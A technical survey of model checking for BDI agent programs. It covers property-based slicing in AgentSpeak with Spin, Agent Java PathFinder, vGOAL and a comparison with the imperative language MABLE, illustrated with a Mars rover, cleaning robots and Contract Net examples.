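### The Mars rover

The rover study drew on an incident with Sojourner, the rover of NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission. On its 22nd Martian day, Sojourner was supposed to back up to a rock called Soufflé and place its spectrometer arm on it. It positioned itself wrongly, collected no useful data and could not go back. Bordini and colleagues wrote an AgentSpeak program of 25 plans for a more flexible rover, which checks its position before using the arm, gives priority to rocks with green patches and sends its data to Earth before its energy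 runs out. They call the scenario abstract and note that planning for a real rover is much more complicated because its computing and other resources are so limited.

The first property they checked requires that whenever the rover places its arm on a rock, it believes it is correctly positioned. Sojourner also needed that belief to be true, since a rover that was wrong about its position would satisfy the property and still misplace its arm.

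Slicing for this property removed the four plans for sending data to Earth, since the rover carries them out only after using the arm. This shortened the runs that Spin had to search, reducing the time by 25.6% and the memory by 33%.

The other property is that once the rover intends to transmit everything that remains from day 22, it must eventually believe it has sent all the spectrometer data it has on Soufflé from that day. Slicing removed only one plan, which makes the rover react to ordinary new targets, but this reduced the time by about 26% and the memory by about 21%. With that plan, each new target that appears during transmission gives the rover a second intention, and removing the plan eliminates the many ways its steps can interleave with those of the transmission.

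Spin has its own slicing algorithm, but it didn't reduce the state space at all. The algorithm is general-purpose, so it cannot use the definitions of desire and intention to decide what is irrelevant. The translation probably makes slicing harder still, because all of an agent's plans use the same few channels and so appear to depend on one another.

### Is the smaller program equivalent?

A slicer that deletes too much can hide errors, because it removes the runs in which they occur. The 2004 paper therefore outlines a proof that a property is true of the slice exactly when it is true of the original. For each kind of formula in the table above, the outline gives an argument that the algorithm marks every plan that could make the formula true. The proof assumes that the dependence graph is correct.

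Bordini, Fisher and colleagues (2009), in *Property-based slicing for agent verification*, followed this with a correctness result based on stuttering equivalence. Two runs are stuttering-equivalent if they go through the same changes in the relevant facts and differ only in how long each situation lasts. If the agent spends fifty steps on something irrelevant in the original program and none in the slice, an LTL formula about the relevant facts that doesn't use the "next" operator has the same truth value in both runs. The article also reports a new rover experiment, in which slicing reduced the time to check one property by 61%.

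That figure comes from *Slicing Agent Programs for more Efficient Verification* (Winikoff, Dennis and Fisher, 2018), which adds that the 2009 team did all its slicing by hand. Winikoff and his colleagues also tested the algorithm on a cruise-control program in Gwendolen, a later BDI language, and found that it removed plans the program needed to run properly, including one that ends a recursion.

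Their description of the original graph suggests how this can happen. The graph links a plan's context directly to each step in the body and does not record the order of the steps. Suppose a plan has the body `!g; a`, and the plan for `g` does nothing that leads to action `a`. There is then no path from the plan for `g` to `a`, so the algorithm would delete that plan when slicing for a property about `a`. But the agent has to finish `g` before it can perform `a`. Without a plan for `g`, the AgentSpeak interpreter discards the goal along with the suspended plan, and `a` never happens. On this reading, "the agent eventually performs `a`" could be true of the original program and false of the slice. The 2009 proof concerns AgentSpeak, and Winikoff and colleagues don't claim to refute it, but anyone reusing the algorithm should check this case.

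### Later versions of slicing

In *State Space Reduction for Model Checking Agent Programs* (2012), Jongmans, Hindriks and van Riemsdijk implemented property-based slicing for GOAL, another agent language. They combined it with partial order reduction, which avoids exploring different orders of steps when the order doesn't affect the result. In their experiments, these techniques performed about as well as they do on conventional programs.

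Winikoff and colleagues changed the graph to follow the order of steps and plans. In their graph, a subgoal leads to the next step only through the end of a plan that achieves it. The graph also covers what happens when a plan fails. Their method can replace irrelevant steps within a plan with a step that does nothing, whereas the original could only keep or delete whole plans. They automated the construction and marking of the graph but did the final simplification by hand, and they left a formal proof of correctness for later.

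They compared the two methods on a pair of Gwendolen programs:

| Program | Version | Plans | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Unsliced | 9 | 12.388 seconds |
| Cruise control | Original slicing | 3 | 5.116 seconds |
| Cruise control | New slicing | 6 | 5.26 seconds |
| Satellites | Unsliced | 35 | About 38 minutes |
| Satellites | Original slicing | 24 | No improvement |
| Satellites | New slicing | 24 | About 27 minutes |

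The original method's slight lead on cruise control means little, because the method had removed plans that the program needed. On the satellite program, which manages a group of satellites in low Earth orbit, the new method cut the number of states from 117,554 to 67,670. Both methods left 24 plans, so the whole gain came from simplifying plans that the original method left intact. The number of plans removed therefore doesn't reliably predict the savings. Deleting eleven plans made no difference here, while deleting one from the Mars rover program saved a quarter of the time.

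## Are programs written as beliefs, goals and plans easier to verify?

Bordini and colleagues argued in 2004 that programs written as beliefs, goals and plans are easier to verify. They drew on Yoav Shoham, who proposed agent-oriented programming in the early 1990s. Shoham reasoned that people constantly use others' beliefs and desires to predict what they will do, so a program written in the same terms should be easier to understand and predict. Bordini and colleagues also gave four reasons specific to verification: their tools check the program itself, properties can refer to beliefs and intentions, agents don't share memory, and people can verify the parts of a system separately.

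### Checking the program itself

Developers who check only a design can still make mistakes when they turn it into code. CASP takes the AgentSpeak source code as input, so the check covers those mistakes too. The search is larger, however, because programs contain more detail than designs, and slicing offsets only part of the increase.

The result also depends on the translator. Jensen (2015) points out in *Model Checking AORTA* that, for a tool that translates several agent languages into a common one, somebody has to establish that the translation is faithful to the original program. Even if it is, the agents may later run on an interpreter that behaves differently from the one in the model. For example, Spin could find a run in which the concert agent gives up because the phone is busy, although in Jason a recovery plan would make it try again.

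Yang and Holvoet (2024), in *Model Checking of vGOAL*, list three limitations of the AgentSpeak(F) method: it checks an abstract version of the system instead of the real implementation, its translation is hard to understand, and it is inefficient. Bordini and colleagues had claimed that the method does check the real implementation, and both descriptions are partly right. The input is the programmer's own code, but Spin searches a Promela model that contains its own interpreter, which may not be the one the agents will use. The difficulty of the translation matters most to anyone who has to confirm that the translator is right. The complaint about efficiency applies much more to the Java version than to the Promela one, because JPF was much slower than Spin.

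### Checking an interpreter's runs

From 2008, Louise Dennis, Fisher, Bordini and others built Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), which doesn't need a separate model of the program. They did so partly because many agent languages were in use, and each would have needed its own translator. Dennis and colleagues describe these translators as tedious and error-prone to write.

AJPF runs an interpreter for the agent language inside JPF. Whoever adds a language builds its interpreter from the Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL), a library of Java classes for belief bases, plans, intentions and the usual steps of a reasoning cycle. The formal definition of an agent language consists largely of rules for how an agent's state may change, and in the AIL each rule becomes a Java class. This rule for adding a belief comes from Bordini, Dennis and colleagues, in *Automated Verification of Multi-Agent Programs*:

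```
⟨BB, +b : I, S⟩  →  ⟨BB ∪ {b}, I, S'⟩
```

BB is the belief base, I is the rest of the current intention, and S is the current stage of the reasoning cycle. If the next step is +b, the agent adds b to BB, removes the step from the intention and moves to stage S'.

To check a property, AJPF negates it and builds an automaton from the negation that accepts exactly the runs that violate the property. It lets one agent complete a reasoning cycle, updates the automaton to match the new state, and then chooses an agent to run next. Later it returns to each choice and tries the alternatives. If a run can take the automaton around an accepting loop forever, the property is false. AJPF checks what an agent believes by calling the interpreter's code, so each language can define belief in its own way.

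With this design, agents can also run on the AIL interpreter after the check, so the deployed interpreter can be the same one that was checked. The design also makes new languages fairly quick to add. Dennis and colleagues needed about two weeks for GOAL and one for SAAPL. They then verified a system in which agents written in GOAL, SAAPL and Gwendolen worked together.

Someone still has to show that the Java classes match the language's definition. Dennis and colleagues implemented a variant of GOAL's published rules and did not prove it equivalent to the original, though they thought a proof was feasible. The problem is smaller for Gwendolen, which was developed from the design of the AIL.

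AJPF is much faster than JPF on its own. In one small test, in which an agent had to pick up an object, JPF took seven minutes and visited 11,080 states, while AJPF took four seconds and visited 11. Most of the saving came from making parts of the reasoning cycle indivisible, and AJPF now checks properties only after a full cycle. It can therefore miss a brief violation, because it won't detect a belief that an agent acquires at the start of a cycle and deletes before the end. Bordini and colleagues leave it to users to avoid properties that depend on such intermediate changes.

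AJPF is much slower than Spin. Dennis and colleagues rewrote the two cleaning robots in Gwendolen, because the AIL interpreter for AgentSpeak was still in development, and checked the property that Spin had verified in 65 seconds. AJPF took nine hours. It explored only 23,655 states, less than a tenth as many as Spin, but spent more than a second on each. JPF had needed about twice as long to check the translated program, but it had since become faster, so the difference doesn't show that running an interpreter is more efficient than translating.

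Yang and Holvoet criticise AJPF for taking these nine hours and return to generating a model, this time one proved correct. Their language, vGOAL, extends GOAL. A translator builds the full state graph by running the same decision-making procedure as the vGOAL interpreter, and they prove that the graph is equivalent to the vGOAL specification. They then pass the graph to NuSMV or Storm, two fast model checkers. They tried the method on a warehouse-style logistics system with three mobile robots. It deals with both faithfulness and speed, but only for agents written in vGOAL.

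### Checking why an agent acts

In ordinary software, a property can describe what a program does. In a BDI program, it can also describe the beliefs and intentions behind an action. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, give an example for a robot that searches collapsed buildings. Here B means that the robot believes something and I that it intends something:

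```
B found_human  ⇒  ◇(B is_free ∨ I make_free)
```

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, then at some point it either believes that the person is free or intends to free them. Someone watching only the robot's movements might not be able to tell whether this is true.

The formula specifies which beliefs and intentions occur and in what order, but not quite why the robot acts. A robot that formed the intention for an unrelated reason would also satisfy it. To find the cause in a particular case, one has to look at which event triggered which plan. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, propose recording this. In their example, a rover patrols a nuclear waste store and an operator asks why it went to waypoint C instead of B. The rover can answer that its sensors reported an obstacle on the way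 to B and that it must not collide with obstacles. AJPF could check the agent's decisions in advance, and the record would explain them afterwards. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented the design.

A more serious objection is that beliefs can be false, like those of a Mars rover that is wrong about its position. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit in their work on autonomous systems and make it part of their method. Instead of trying to prove that nothing bad ever happens, they prove something about what the agent believes:

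```
□ ¬bad     becomes     □ B ¬bad
```

They argue that nobody can guarantee a machine's effects in the real world, but that one can check that it never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe. They have in mind agents that take over from a human pilot or operator. People will want to know whether such an agent makes the decisions a person would have made with the same information.

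Checking an agent's choices against its beliefs is a sensible standard for the part of the system that makes decisions, but a weak one for the whole system. An agent whose sensors miss every obstacle can go on believing it is safe until it crashes. Someone also has to verify the sensors, which can't be done by checking the agent's beliefs.

### Private mental states

Many errors in concurrent software arise when two processes use the same variable at once, or when each waits for something the other holds. Bordini and colleagues claimed in 2004 that multi-agent systems inherently avoid these errors. No agent can read or change another's beliefs, and agents can influence one another's mental states only by sending messages. If several agents need the same resource, one of them usually owns it and allocates it through a negotiation or a market.

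Agents that share no variables can't overwrite each other's data, but they can still deadlock if each waits for the other's reply. Bordini and colleagues acknowledged that a protocol for sharing resources can also go wrong, for example by leaving one agent waiting forever, so people have to verify these protocols too. They hoped for libraries of protocols that experts had already verified, so that programmers would only need to check that their agents followed the rules.

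Conflicts over data can also arise within a single agent, because all its intentions use the same belief base. The cleaning robot had this kind of error when it began a second delivery in the middle of the first, although neither delivery was wrong in itself. The AIL includes steps that lock and unlock an intention, so that a language can prevent an agent from switching to another intention at a bad moment. Programmers of conventional concurrent software use locks for much the same purpose.

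### Verifying the parts separately

Bordini and colleagues distinguished three levels at which people could verify a multi-agent system. The top level is the protocols agents use to interact, the middle level is each agent's reasoning, and the bottom level is the ordinary code that carries out its actions. For the Mars rover, the bottom level would include the image-processing software that determines whether a path is safe. One would check that software with conventional tools, then assume its results are correct when checking the rover's plans.

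Dividing the work this way keeps each search small, but a mistaken assumption about one level can invalidate the results for another. For example, the plans that used the robots' action next(slot) were correct only if that action skipped the incinerator's slot. The environment model, which the user writes by hand, is also an assumption.

Dennis and colleagues' work on autonomous systems assumes much less about the environment. They first work out from the agent's program what information, or percepts, it could receive. The model checker then tries every combination of these percepts instead of simulating a world that produces them. An agent that passes will behave correctly in any environment, provided that its sensors report in the expected terms.

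This is an over-approximation, so the search covers everything that could really happen and some things that could not. A proof therefore carries over to the real system, but a counterexample may depend on something impossible, such as a rover perceiving that it is in two places at once. Users can rule out such cases by adding assumptions as explicit logical formulas, which other people can see and question, whereas assumptions built into a simulated world are easy to overlook. The number of combinations of percepts grows quickly, and ten independent yes-or-no percepts allow 1,024 combinations each time new information arrives.

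Dennis and colleagues check each agent separately, which keeps verification manageable, and then combine the results by deduction. For example, if one agent always answers a request, and another always succeeds when it gets an answer, the pair will succeed. In 2004, Bordini and colleagues had expected combinations of model checking and deduction to be important in harder cases, where unknown agents could join a system or agents changed over time. They warned that it was far from clear whether anyone could handle either case satisfactorily.

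In *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*, Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) consider agents that must change their plans, such as a rover whose wheels have worn out so that an action no longer has the effect its plans rely on. They propose an agent that notices repeated failures, learns a new description of the action, and has an automated planner repair the affected plans. AJPF would then verify the agent again before it used the repaired plans. They hope to identify changes that don't require a complete new check, which could determine whether the approach is practical, given AJPF's speed. They also note that current methods cannot directly verify the learning algorithms. Checking the repaired plans would show what the agent does if the new description is accurate, but would not establish that the description is accurate.

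### A comparison with imperative code

None of these arguments shows that the same task is easier to verify in AgentSpeak than in a conventional language. The natural comparison is with MABLE, an imperative language described in *Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006). It resembles C, with loops, functions and assignments. Its compiler translates programs into Promela, and Spin checks them, as in CASP. Wooldridge and Fisher both worked on MABLE and co-wrote the 2004 article with two others.

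MABLE agents also have beliefs, desires and intentions, stored as facts that a programmer can add, remove or test. Facts can be nested, so one agent can have beliefs about another's intentions, which CASP's property language cannot express. Wooldridge and colleagues used this to check whether agents were sincere. In one example, agent1 chooses one of three facts and sends it to agent2. The property was that agent1 believes a is 10 whenever it is about to send "a is 10". The property held when they checked it with Spin. It failed when they deleted the line that gave agent1 the belief and let agents send messages without checking their beliefs.

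Properties about beliefs therefore don't require a program made of plans. AgentSpeak adds a closer link between an agent's intentions and its behaviour. An AgentSpeak agent intends something only if it has chosen a plan for it, and it acts by running such plans. A MABLE agent can store an intention that no part of its code ever acts on. MABLE also has variables that all agents can read and write, with locks to protect them, so it lacks the separation between agents that Bordini and colleagues considered an advantage.

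Wooldridge and colleagues argue that programmers should be able to use the tools they prefer and then verify the result. They object to logic-based languages partly because reasoning while the program runs can be slow. This objection applies less to AgentSpeak than to some other languages they discuss, because its interpreter mostly matches events to plans that a programmer has already written.

Either approach could plausibly produce the smaller search. MABLE's compiler can turn a loop directly into a Promela loop, while every AgentSpeak model has to include an interpreter. Wooldridge and colleagues decided against making MABLE more like Java because the model would have needed an interpreter for objects, which would almost certainly have made verification impossible. On the other hand, AgentSpeak's plans give a slicer clear units to remove, whereas Spin's general-purpose slicer found nothing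 to remove in the translated rover program.

Neither group reports a measured comparison of the two languages. The closest they come is checking versions of the same protocol, Contract Net, in which a manager announces a task, other agents bid, and the manager awards the task to one bidder. The MABLE version has three agents and about 250 lines of code, and Spin took about six minutes to verify each of two properties on a 500 MHz PC. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF, but in their version the manager contacts one agent at a time and accepts the first offer, so the results can't be compared.

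The MABLE results are also questionable, and the familiar code did not make the mistakes in them easy to see. One property requires that somebody is eventually awarded the task. In the published program, the task needs a capacity of 10, and each bidder's capacity is chosen at random from 8, 10 and 15. If both bidders get 8, both refuse and nobody is awarded the task, so the property should have failed. The other property was supposed to mean that an agent eventually performs the task for a different reward, but its formula only requires the original reward, 5, to be less than a variable that the program sets to 65,535.

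Winikoff's *BDI Agent Testability Revisited* extends an earlier analysis, which calculated that BDI programs have far more possible paths than procedural programs of the same size. Testing every path is therefore likely to be infeasible. Covering every step from one point in the program to the next at least once takes far fewer tests, but it can miss errors that depend on a particular combination of steps. This makes BDI programs look harder to test than procedural ones, and strengthens the case for model checking them. It doesn't settle whether they are also harder to model check, because a model checker explores each state only once, however many paths lead to it.
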